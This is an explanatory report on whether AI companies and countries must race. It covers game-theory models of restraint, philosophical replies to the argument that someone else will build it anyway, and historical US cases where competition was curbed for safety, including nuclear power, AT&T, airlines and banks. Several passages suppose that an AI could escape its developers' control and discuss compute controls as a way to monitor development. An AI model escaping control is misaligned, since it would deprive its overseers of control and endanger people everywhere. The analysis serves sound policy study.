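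Grace stressed that her numbers were invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of the research. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, a player whose rival held back should do the same once the risk passed about 8 percent. But the upper threshold would stay at 90 percent, because in this game a second builder adds no danger. A larger loss from catastrophe therefore makes it easier for two players to hold back together, but gives neither a reason to hold back against a rival that is certain to build. They would have that reason only if a second builder added danger, for example because its AI might escape control even if the first one didn't.

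She also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one case, AI built without safety work has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. In this model the best choice is to put all effort into safety and let the rival win, though most people would conclude that they should race. This is because half of the benefit of one side's safety work passes to the other, and making the rival's AI half safe is better than an even chance of winning with an unsafe one.

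The result would change if the rival ignored the research, and Grace said her models probably weren't very good. But they do show that rushing isn't necessarily wise just because a rival is rushing.

Grace returned to this point in an essay on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet. If chess champions play chess in a hall where all the prizes are for checkers, she argued, the event is not really a chess tournament, however hard they play. Similarly, AI companies may all be racing even though racing is a bad way to get what they want. She compared them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, when each horse may contain either treasure or soldiers.

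Unlike a city that leaves the Trojan horse outside, a country that holds back on AI is fully protected only if its rivals hold back too, because an AI that escapes in one country may harm every other.

Racing may also make sense for a company but not for everyone else. In TIME in 2023, Grace observed that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune may care a great deal. A government has no reason to treat the company's incentives as fixed, since it can change them with taxes, liability or a ban.

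### Why both racing and restraint can last

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with payoffs that make racing the best choice whatever a rival does, then revise them. They argue that racing is less attractive than those payoffs suggest because it raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, even for the winner. The winner's lead may also be too small to let it dominate, since a rival that falls behind can steal the winner's model or sabotage its data center. They also raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that hold back can work together on safety.

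Before this last change, even a slight chance that the rival would race was enough to justify racing. After it, a country should race only if it thinks the chance is above two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what happened. They consider that case unrealistic, but many defenders of racing have it in mind.

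Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 essay on restraint. He imagined a country that expects a 50 percent chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country has a good reason to rush if its rival is rushing, but otherwise rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

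Whether a country should prefer mutual restraint to rushing alone depends on how bad it thinks a world led by its rival would be. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by the country itself is worth 1, and slowing down together leads to something halfway between the two countries' preferred worlds. Mutual restraint is then better if the country values its rival's world at more than about 0.11. But a government that considers foreign rule worse than extinction may prefer to rush, even if it agrees about the technology with a government that prefers restraint.

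Carlsmith granted that some actors might not fit this game. A government that doesn't believe AI could escape control sees no benefit in slowing down and will rush no matter what others do. Persuading that government of the danger may then matter more than its rivals' promises to hold back.

### How long could restraint last?

Carlsmith distinguished restraint by one actor from restraint by several. A company with a lead can spend it on safety work without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race, but the remaining companies will go on creating the danger. Collective restraint avoids both problems. Within a single country, a government can require every company to prove its systems safe. Carlsmith was more optimistic about this than about agreements between rival countries, though still fairly pessimistic overall. He granted several objections,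 which mostly concern international restraint:

- **Better algorithms:** the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. If the leaders paused and this continued, a secret project with a tenth of their computing power could catch up in a little over two years.
- **Secrets:** inspectors would need to study a country's most valuable AI methods to judge whether its next system was safe. Few governments would trust an international body not to leak them.
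- **Concentrated power:** an authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might abuse its strength.
- **Lost ground:** democracies might give up a lead that authoritarian states then use to dominate them.
- **Delay:** safe AI might prevent deaths and other catastrophes, so each year of waiting has a cost.

Carlsmith thought the last objection justified limits on a pause, but not a refusal to consider one. By his rough estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by at least some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expected safety research to achieve that easily in the early years of a pause, but perhaps not to keep doing so for decades.

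If the first objection is right, competition may not keep getting easier to change with time. Governments may need years to build trust and negotiate, but by then dangerous AI may require so little computing power that nobody can monitor its development. Carlsmith thought that controls on computing power could work for at least a few years, but doubted that they could last several decades. An agreement that is too ambitious for this year may therefore be possible in three years but too late in fifteen.

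Even a short delay can change what people are able to do next. Grace noted that politics often shifts within a year and that public opinion can shift faster, as it did when Covid spread in February 2020. A one-year delay might therefore give voters time to demand a second one.

A country can also make the race safer before anyone agrees to slow down. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly recommends sharing methods of controlling AI, because no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence.

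### "If I don't, someone else will"

The companies' main reason for building AI they consider dangerous is that others will build it if they don't. Glover (1975) discussed the same reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, using the example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if nobody did this work, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses.

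Glover took the excuse seriously because he judged actions by their consequences. He rejected the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?", because it can lead people to ignore what others will really do. A country that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be destroyed if no other country followed.

Glover thought a better reply was to consider all the effects of taking the job. The scientist could do something more useful instead. Refusing on principle might influence colleagues, and it would leave the scientist free to campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some of these effects can reinforce themselves in what he called spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, others lose confidence and sell too.

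Glover admitted that these effects may be negligible for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, but not for someone like the philosopher Bertrand Russell, whose refusal could matter enormously. A frontier AI company is more like Russell, because it has only a few competitors and they watch it closely. It is also harder to replace than the scientist. If it stopped, others would hire its staff and serve its customers, but probably not all at once. In Gan's model, one company's restraint makes a catastrophe considerably less likely.

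A company may also say that its contribution to the danger is too small to matter. Glover answered this with a story in which a hundred bandits steal lunch from a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, no villager notices the loss from any single bandit, but every villager goes hungry. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for ethics students, explains Glover's principle that each person who contributes to a harm is responsible for a fraction of it. By the same reasoning, a company that raises the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point has done a small part of a very large harm.

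### Can you take your own bad behavior as given?

Planning around what others will do is ordinary prudence, but philosophers disagree about whether to plan around your own future misconduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives the example of someone invited to an ex-partner's wedding. It would be best to go and be pleasant, and second best to decline, but if they go, they will freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day. Actualists think that facts about what you would freely do later affect what you ought to do now, as *Probabilism* explains, and possibilists think they don't. An actualist would therefore usually tell the guest to decline, while a possibilist would tell them to go and be pleasant.

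A careful AI company faces a similar choice when it decides whether to develop frontier models. Developing them might do the most good if the company stays careful, but the most harm if it gives in to its investors. If its founders expect to give in, an actualist would tell them to stay out. So a company that plans around its rivals' recklessness should also plan around its own likely failings.

The philosopher Travis Timmerman describes a view on which practical advice can take a person's failings into account and recommend a wrong act now to prevent a worse one later. The act is still morally wrong. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a related point about whole societies in *Utopophobia* (2020). He argues that people's unwillingness to do what justice requires does not show that they are unable to do it, though a practical plan may still have to concede that they won't. A legislator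 may sensibly prepare for an AI safety law to fail, but legislators who vote it down can't excuse themselves by saying that passing it was impossible.

What counts as one's own conduct depends on who "we" refers to, and Grace thought people used that word carelessly in these arguments. If "we" means Anthropic, OpenAI's haste is someone else's decision, but both companies' haste is our own if "we" means the American AI industry or the government that regulates it.

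### Does the lack of a world government force countries to race?

No government stands above the United States and China, so many people assume that each must rely on its own strength. International relations scholars call this self-help, and they call the lack of a higher authority anarchy. Wendt (1992) argued in *Anarchy is what States Make of it* that anarchy does not by itself produce self-help or power politics. He called both "institutions, not essential features of anarchy", because states produce them through how they treat one another. He thought states could change their relations through repeated cooperation and deliberate effort.

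Wendt's argument counts against treating an AI race as inevitable just because no higher authority can enforce a treaty, but it doesn't show that any one country can end the race. Wendt also considered the case of a single predatory state, which, according to adambrown.info's summary of his article, would force the others to respond. The political scientist Fiammenghi, in an article also called *Anarchy is what states make of it*, considers that slogan true only in a trivial sense. A power struggle obviously ends if every state refuses to take part, but a government still has to decide what to do when it doesn't know whether the others will refuse. Wendt's argument is therefore more useful for planning US-China relations over the next ten years than for deciding how to respond to a new Chinese model this month.

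### A test for realism

Four questions help to tell a realistic plan from one that treats competition as a fact of nature:

1. Who could change the competition, alone or with others?
2. Could they do it before the decision has to be made?
3. If rivals are certain to go ahead, does joining them really lead to a better result?
4. Does the plan leave room for a later change, or make one harder?

Suppose a company needs six more weeks to test a model, and its rival will release a similar one next week. Nobody can stop the rival in a week, so it is realistic for the company to take that release as given. But it still has to ask whether releasing its own model early would help. If the model might escape control, a second release adds to the danger, and the company should finish its tests and accept the lost sales. If the worst likely failure is a few wrong answers, it may reasonably release early.

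The company would be treating competition as a natural fact if it used the same release to justify matching its rival's pace for the next five years. This would be even clearer if it also lobbied against any law requiring both companies to finish their tests. If it had good objections to a particular law, it could propose a better one.

Suppose the US government is considering a law that would make every company wait six months before releasing its most capable models. The government can't treat the race between American companies as given, because it writes the rules they compete under. But it can't change China's AI program much this year, so it should estimate how much of its lead over China the US would lose by waiting, and how much the delay would improve safety. If the lead is short and safety tests during the delay would find little, rejecting the law could be realistic.

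But the government would have no such excuse for refusing to discuss a joint slowdown over the next ten years. It could not assume that China would never agree, because China's answer depends partly on what the United States offers and how each side could check that the other was complying. Grace pointed out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both slow down, and the United States would accept. If Chinese officials are reluctant to slow down for the same reason, an American proposal could work just as well.

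## What happened when governments suspended competition for safety or reliability?

The US government has sometimes decided that an industry was too dangerous or too important for ordinary competition. In nuclear power, telephones, airlines and banking, it kept rivals out, fixed prices or took over completely, and later allowed more competition. Economists can therefore compare these industries with and without competition, which they can't yet do for AI. The effect of competition is usually hard to isolate, because safety rules and technology often changed at about the same time. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a milder case, in which companies agreed to inspect one another.

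| Regime | What it restricted | Legal basis | Stated reason | Why it ended or lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly, 1946–1954 | Private ownership of nuclear material and reactors | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | National defense | Congress wanted private investment; weapons are still a state monopoly |
| Bell telephone system, until 1984 | Rival networks and equipment | State rules and the Communications Act of 1934 | One reliable network for everyone | An antitrust suit broke it up |
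| Airline controls, 1938–1978 | New airlines, routes and fares | Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 | Safety and orderly growth | Congress came to prefer competition |
| Bank controls, 1930s–1980s | Interest on deposits, new banks and branches | Several laws, chiefly the Banking Act of 1933 | Fewer bank failures | Savers moved their money elsewhere |
| INPO, since 1979 | Secrecy between operators about safety | Private agreement, with a federal regulator behind it | No second Three Mile Island | One plant's accident threatens every operator |

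### Nuclear power without competitors

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, only the federal government could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs and reactors) or the plants that produced it. A new agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, hired companies such as General Electric to run these plants, but they could not start nuclear businesses of their own. Congress listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the law's aims but ranked it below defense.

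No private company built a bomb, so in that respect the monopoly worked. But the law did not bind other governments. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 with help from spies inside the American project. Britain, whose wartime cooperation with the US the law had ended, tested one in 1952. That year the US government brought back some rivalry by opening a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to spur on the first one at Los Alamos.

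Safety inside the monopoly was often poor. In 1949, staff at the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine without warning people nearby. The experiment was meant to help detect Soviet plants. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test was more than twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The commission was the only legal buyer of American uranium, yet it claimed it had no authority over ventilation in the mines, and hundreds of miners later died of lung cancer. Cleaning up Hanford alone will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

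The commission's officials were in a hurry because of the Soviet Union, not because of a commercial rival, and no independent regulator could overrule them.

Congress loosened the monopoly in August 1954. It wanted private money for nuclear power and worried about falling behind other countries, since a Soviet reactor had begun supplying electricity that June and Britain was building a much larger one. Companies could now own reactors under a government license. They still hesitated because insurers would not cover a major accident, so in 1957 Congress limited the total liability for one accident to $560 million and committed the government to paying most of it. Congress thus attracted private companies partly by leaving the public to bear some of the cost of an accident. The commission continued to promote and regulate the industry until 1975, when a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission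 took over regulation.

### Plant operators who inspect one another

In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. In March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there had never heard about the Ohio incident. They misread their instruments, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The information had not reached them because nobody had made sure that electricity companies shared it, not because the companies were competing. Most had a legal monopoly in their own region and little to lose by sharing.

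Nine months later the companies founded INPO. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends around two weeks watching a plant at work, and INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but INPO's head presents them at a meeting of the companies' chief executives. The companies' shared insurer also considers them when setting premiums.

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, a typical reactor went a whole year without an automatic shutdown and produced about 91 percent of its maximum output, up from 63 percent. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also demanded better training and control rooms after the accident and had stationed more inspectors at the plants.

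Joseph Rees describes how much INPO depended on the regulator in his history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO criticized the managers of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives left.

Around 2000, regulated US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that competed to sell electricity on the open market. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman compared these reactors with the others and found that safety did not get worse after the sales and improved on some measures.

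A company in a competitive market loses money whenever its reactor stops, which gives it a reason to maintain the reactor well but also to put off inspections. In late 2001 the owner of Davis-Besse persuaded the regulator to let it delay an inspection by about six weeks. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving less than a centimeter of metal. INPO had missed the problem too.

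The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) costs its members roughly $100 million a year, while cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. INPO has lasted mainly because its members know that another serious accident might lead the public to demand the closure of every plant, including the well-run ones.

### One telephone company for nearly everyone

The United States had competing telephone companies before it had a regulated monopoly. After Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies started up, and by 1907 they had about half of all telephones. Many of their networks did not connect with the Bell system, so some shopkeepers paid for two telephones to reach all their customers. AT&T, which owned the Bell system, promised a single network for everyone. It settled an antitrust complaint in 1913 by agreeing to carry the independents' long-distance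 calls, and regulators then mostly kept competitors out of its territory. They also let AT&T forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment, on the grounds that a faulty device might damage the network.

Under its monopoly, AT&T ran a generally reliable network. Its engineers designed their electronic switches to be out of service for no more than two hours in forty years. When a fire in 1975 destroyed equipment in a Manhattan exchange and cut off 170,000 telephones, AT&T restored service in about three weeks by drawing on its own factories, laboratories and workers across the country. The share of households with a telephone rose from 35 percent in 1920 to about 93 percent in 1980, although rising incomes would have helped under any system. But AT&T underestimated demand in New York so badly that one Manhattan exchange was barely usable for weeks in 1969.

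Under this system, customers paid high long-distance prices, which subsidized local calls, and waited longer for new inventions. An AT&T engineer built a working answering machine in the 1930s, but the company shelved it, fearing that people would use the telephone less if someone might record them. In the 1950s, AT&T fought for years against the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep a conversation private. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated the industry, took AT&T's side until a court overruled it.

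In 1968 the FCC decided that customers could attach other companies' equipment to the telephone network if it did no harm, and in the 1970s it set technical standards for such equipment. Any company could then sell a telephone that met them. The network kept working, so the standards were evidently enough to protect it without a monopoly on equipment.

The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and the company gave up its local networks on January 1, 1984. Adjusted for inflation, long-distance prices fell by roughly half over the next decade, partly because regulators moved some costs onto local bills.

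Two large failures followed. In January 1990, faulty software blocked about half of the calls on AT&T's long-distance network for nine hours. In the summer of 1991, software from the supplier DSC Communications cut off about ten million customers. DSC had skipped its usual weeks of testing because it had changed only a few lines of code. Competition may have made DSC impatient, but a supplier to a monopoly could also have thought the change too small to need testing.

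The FCC responded by making companies report serious failures. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US standards agency, used the reports from 1992 to 1994 to calculate that the network worked more than 99.999 percent of the time, failing for about five minutes a year. AT&T had not filed such reports in its monopoly years, so it isn't clear whether reliability rose or fell, but it did not collapse.

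### What happened to air safety after 1978

Airlines provide the strongest evidence that competition doesn't have to erode safety, because the US government stopped controlling fares and routes but kept its safety rules.

In the *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938), Congress instructed regulators to assure "the highest degree of safety", to prevent "unfair or destructive competitive practices", and to allow competition only as far as the sound development of air travel required. Navasarkian (2022), in *Economic Regulation of the Commercial Aviation Sector*, describes the act as the country's first comprehensive system of airline regulation, covering prices, routes and safety together. But Congress put fares and routes in one part of the law and the licensing of pilots and aircraft in another, so it could later repeal the economic controls without repealing the licensing rules.

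The Civil Aeronautics Board, which ran the economic controls, admitted no new national airline in forty years. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) reports that in 1958 a single airline dominated 23 of the hundred largest routes, and two airlines dominated another 57. The board also set fares, so airlines competed by flying more often, and by the early 1970s their planes were less than half full.

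Passengers paid for the empty seats through higher fares. In the mid-1960s the cheapest flight between Boston and Washington cost $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines flew only within California, so the board had no power over it. It flew the same kind of aircraft between Los Angeles and San Francisco, a route only 59 miles shorter, and charged $11.43.

The controls may have improved safety indirectly. The board refused to let airlines with older planes charge less, which pushed them to buy new ones sooner. *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* (Savage, 1999) links the great improvement in safety in the 1960s to the arrival of jets and better air traffic control.

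By the mid-1970s, economists were pointing to cheap flights within California, inflation had made high fares a political issue, and Senator Edward Kennedy had held hearings on the board's failings. In the *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, Congress called for "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" but insisted on "no diminution" of safety. The act also required an annual report on whether deregulation was making flying more dangerous. In the first report, *The Effect of the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, Transportation Secretary Neil Goldschmidt told Congress that investigators had not found deregulation to be a direct cause of any accident in 1979.

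*Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviewed the research from the following decade. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Among the established airlines, accidents per million departures were 54 percent lower in 1979–85 than in 1970–78. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, whereas they should have become relatively more common if airlines had saved money on maintenance at the expense of safety. Worldwide, the risk of death continued to fall, from 1 in 750,000 boardings in 1978–87 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News.

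Flying had been getting safer for decades, though, so the question is whether it would have improved faster under the old controls. Rose found no statistically significant change in the trend. Savage, with several more years of data, found that deaths per passenger mile had kept falling roughly as before, at least until a series of bad crashes in the mid-1990s. But accidents per departure had stopped falling in about 1980 and were well above the earlier trend. He thought this was mainly because safety technology had stopped improving, and doubted that deregulation was to blame.

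### Where competition did strain air safety

Some of the fears about deregulation were reasonable. Rose found in earlier research that when an airline's profit margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate was more than 15 percent lower the next year. The link seemed to hold for small and medium-sized airlines, but not for the largest. In a 1986 survey that Savage describes, half of the pilots said their airlines had at least sometimes pressed them to fly with broken equipment that should have grounded the plane. Pilots at unprofitable airlines were more likely to think deregulation had harmed safety. The pilots' union ran the survey, however, and had its own reasons to dislike deregulation.

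In 1979–86, passengers on new airlines had a 1 in 870,000 risk of death per flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the new airlines' figure was based on only three fatal accidents among 19 airlines that carried relatively few people, and Rose found no significant difference between the two groups by most other measures.

Competition also increased the regulator's workload. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was losing staff. Inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5, and an official admitted that most routine inspections had not been done. Savage thought it impossible to know how close this had come to causing more accidents.

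He estimated that deregulation led to between 9 and 12 extra deaths in the air each year:

- **New airlines:** about 1.3 deaths.
- **Airlines in financial trouble:** about 2.5.
- **Small commuter planes replacing jets:** between 5.2 and 8.

But lower fares also persuaded people to fly instead of drive, and driving is much more dangerous. Savage estimated that this prevented 200 to 300 road deaths a year, so deregulation probably saved lives overall.

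Commuter airlines faced more competition and stricter safety rules at the same time. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for their pilots, training, maintenance and equipment. Commuter passengers' risk of death in 1979–85 was less than half what it was in 1970–78. Rose thought the rules had a dramatic effect, while Savage gave more credit to the larger planes with better engines that the airlines bought as their traffic grew.

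Competition may also have helped passengers punish unsafe airlines. Before deregulation, a fatal crash had almost no effect on how many people flew with the airline. Afterward, the airline may have lost 10 to 15 percent of a month's traffic, though this estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant. Manufacturers may have feared the regulator more. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, its maker's shares fell about 10 percent in four days, then another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10.

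All of these airlines still needed the FAA's approval to fly. Their record therefore shows that safety can improve while airlines compete if a regulator enforces minimum standards, but it doesn't show what competing airlines would have done without a regulator.

The economic benefits of airline deregulation are harder to measure than its supporters often suggest. Borenstein and Rose calculate that fares in 2011 were about 26 percent lower than the old official formula would have set them, which would have saved passengers about $31 billion that year. But the formula assumed that planes were 55 percent full, and by 2011 they were 83 percent full. Adjusting for this could eliminate the whole saving, unless deregulation led airlines to fill more of their seats.

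### Banks with something to lose

About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Many people blamed competition. They believed banks had offered depositors too much interest and then made risky loans to pay for it. The Banking Act of 1933 banned interest on checking accounts and let the Federal Reserve cap the interest on savings, under Regulation Q. It also separated ordinary banking from most securities dealing and created federal deposit insurance. Other laws limited new banks and branches.

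From the mid-1940s to 1981, fewer than twenty banks failed in a typical year. Between 1980 and 1994, more than 1,600 failed or needed government help. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the explanation that growing competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, meaning its license and the future profits that came with it. Banks with less to lose would have made riskier investments and kept less of their own capital to absorb losses.

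Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, turned this idea into a model. Suppose that a bank takes in $100 of deposits each year. Prudent loans bring back $110. A gamble brings back $120 with a probability of 80 percent and $60 otherwise, which is $108 on average, so it is the worse investment. If the gamble fails, the bank closes and the deposit insurer covers the rest of the loss. If the bank values next year's profits at 90 percent of this year's, each strategy is worth this much to its owners:

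| Interest paid to depositors | Always prudent | Always gambling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $80 | $51 |
| 6% | $40 | $40 |
| 7% | $30 | $37 |

Competition for deposits pushes the interest rate up. Above 6 percent, prudent banking earns so little that the owners prefer to gamble. In general, a bank stays prudent if

G ≤ (1 − θ)δV

where G is the extra profit it expects from gambling this year, θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ is the weight it gives to next year's profits, and V is the value of remaining a prudent bank. A cap on interest rates works by raising V.

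Regulators can also set capital requirements, which make bank owners risk more of their own money. Hellmann and colleagues found that this helps less than it seems to, because capital is expensive and holding more of it reduces the future profits that make a bank careful. In their model, a capital requirement combined with a cap on deposit rates always allows a better outcome than a capital requirement alone. Limiting the number of banks is less effective than a cap, because each bank can still raise its rate to take deposits from the others.

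Under the real caps, banks still competed for customers by offering free toasters and opening more branches, which used up some of the profits that were supposed to keep them careful. When inflation soared in the 1970s, bank deposits earned far less than market rates, and many savers moved their money to money market funds, which were exempt from the caps and paid higher returns. These funds grew from less than $5 billion in 1977 to more than $180 billion by the end of 1981. Congress had already voted in 1980 to phase out the caps by 1986.

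Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, called the evidence on competition and risk "mixed" and described how less competition can increase risk. Banks with few rivals can charge higher interest rates, which give borrowers more reason to take risks. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $115 or a risky one that returns $122 half the time and nothing otherwise. If it must repay $104, the safe project earns it $11 and the risky one $9 on average. If it must repay $112, the safe project earns it $3 and the risky one $5 on average, so the bank has made its own loan riskier by raising the interest rate.

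Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2007) tested this argument in *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations*, using data from about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 less industrialized countries. They found that banks in more competitive markets were less likely to fail. So the effect of competition on banks probably depends on whether it mainly reduces their profits or mainly lowers the rates their borrowers pay.

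American history can't show whether restricting competition made banks safer, because too much else changed. The decades with few bank failures also had deposit insurance, which stops most bank runs, and a growing economy. Many of the institutions that failed in the 1980s were savings and loan associations, which had made thirty-year mortgages at fixed rates and lost heavily once the interest they paid to savers rose. Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account in 1980, and regulators let many insolvent associations stay open and take big risks. Hellmann and colleagues put the losses from that crisis at $180 billion.

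In Keeley's explanation, as in the AI models of Fudenberg and Koh, companies are careful only about losses that they would bear themselves.

### Foreign rivals, easy copying and missing tests

Airline regulators could limit competition without losing domestic passengers to foreign airlines, because American law bars those airlines from carrying passengers between American cities. A Chinese AI company can reach American customers over the internet, and its government may also want AI for military use. The government's nuclear monopoly is a closer parallel to AI. Congress loosened the monopoly for power plants, partly because of progress abroad, but kept it for weapons even after other countries had built their own. A government can restrain its own companies while competing with other countries if it does the dangerous work itself, but it may then rush for its own reasons, as the Atomic Energy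 Commission did.

Nuclear material is hard to make and fairly easy to count, whereas competitors can quickly imitate a new AI method, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1. As the rise of money market funds showed, a restriction can fail once companies it doesn't cover offer nearly the same product. Advanced chips are more like nuclear material, which is one reason some proposals would control chips instead of models.

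Hendrycks recommended an approval system for AI similar to the FAA's. But by 1978 the FAA already had decades of experience judging whether an aircraft was fit to fly, while Anthropic has found that its tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Much of the FAA's knowledge came from crashes, which investigators could study before the next plane was built. An AI catastrophe might be too large to learn from in this way, so regulators would need good tests before the first one, and less competition could give them more time to develop those tests.

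## Can policy change which kinds of AI get built?

The rules for airlines and banks mostly changed how hard companies competed. A government can also change what companies compete to build, without limiting how hard they compete. Directed technical change is the economic theory that profits and policy determine which kinds of technology get invented. Inventors in this theory want profit as much as companies do in models of an AI race, but they can choose among several technologies, and a tax or subsidy can change which one is most profitable.

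### Clean and dirty energy

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, applied the theory to climate change. In their model, an economy can produce its goods with clean or dirty energy. In each period, every scientist picks one of the two and tries to improve its machines, and a scientist who succeeds gets a patent for that period. Scientists therefore compare what they can expect to earn:

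Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1 − α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here c stands for clean and d for dirty. Π is the expected profit from research, η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of each kind of energy, L is the number of workers producing it, and A is how advanced its technology already is. α is how much production relies on machines.

High prices attract scientists to the less advanced technology, because its output is scarce. A large market attracts them to the more widely used technology. Scientists also gain more from improving a technology that is already good, because they build on earlier work. If customers can easily switch between clean and dirty energy, the last two effects outweigh the first, and scientists all work on whichever technology is well ahead.

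Prices and markets depend in turn on how advanced each technology is. Apart from a small term for current research, the expression therefore reduces to

Πc/Πd = (ηc/ηd) × (Ac/Ad)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily customers can replace one kind of energy with the other. If α is 1/3, as in the paper's numerical example, and ε is 4, the exponent is 2. Suppose research is equally likely to succeed in both fields. A clean technology half as advanced as the dirty one is then only a quarter as profitable to improve. Scientists stay with the dirty technology, and the gap widens. A subsidy on the profits from clean inventions can reverse this:

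| Clean technology's level, compared with dirty | Profit from improving it, compared with dirty | Subsidy needed to attract scientists |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 11% | 800% |
| One half | 25% | 300% |
| Three quarters | 56% | 78% |
| Equal | 100% | Almost none |

Once the clean technology is slightly ahead, scientists prefer it even without government support, so the subsidy can end. If clean technology improves by 2 percent a year while the dirty one stays the same, it takes about 35 years to catch up when it starts half as advanced, and about 55 years when it starts a third as advanced. Delay is therefore harmful, and in one version of the paper's example, waiting ten years to act did as much harm as a permanent 8.5 percent cut in consumption.

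A tax on dirty energy also pushes research toward clean energy, but Acemoglu and colleagues recommended combining it with a subsidy. In one case, the tax had to start 40 times as high without the subsidy.

The subsidy can end only if clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy. If the economy always needs more of both, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect. And if research can only make dirty machines pollute less, the subsidy has to be permanent, because the dirty machines stay in use.

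### Do inventors respond to prices?

*Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a review by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), finds ample evidence that energy prices affect what people invent. One of the best studies, *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), examined car-related patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005. Because fuel taxes differ between countries and companies depend on different markets, the study used the countries where each company had taken out patents before 1986 to estimate the fuel price it faced.

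When fuel prices were 10 percent higher, a company took out about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. Companies also tended to stick with the type of technology they had worked on before. In a simulation with fuel prices at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car inventions did not overtake the stock of dirty ones until well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices brought this forward to 2020. But government research subsidies had no significant effect on patents, which fits poorly with a theory that recommends them.

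*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) examined how drug companies responded to the aging of the baby boomers. Demand fell for drugs taken by young Americans and rose for drugs taken by middle-aged ones, for reasons unrelated to medical science. Companies shifted toward the growing markets, and the number of new nongeneric drugs grew roughly in proportion to market size. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* found a smaller effect, with a 10 percent larger market leading to only 2.5 percent more treatments.

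Incentives may redirect finished products more easily than the research those products depend on. Medicare Part D began covering older Americans' prescription drugs in 2006, which enlarged the market for those drugs. *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins) found that this had no effect on biomedical research over the following decade.

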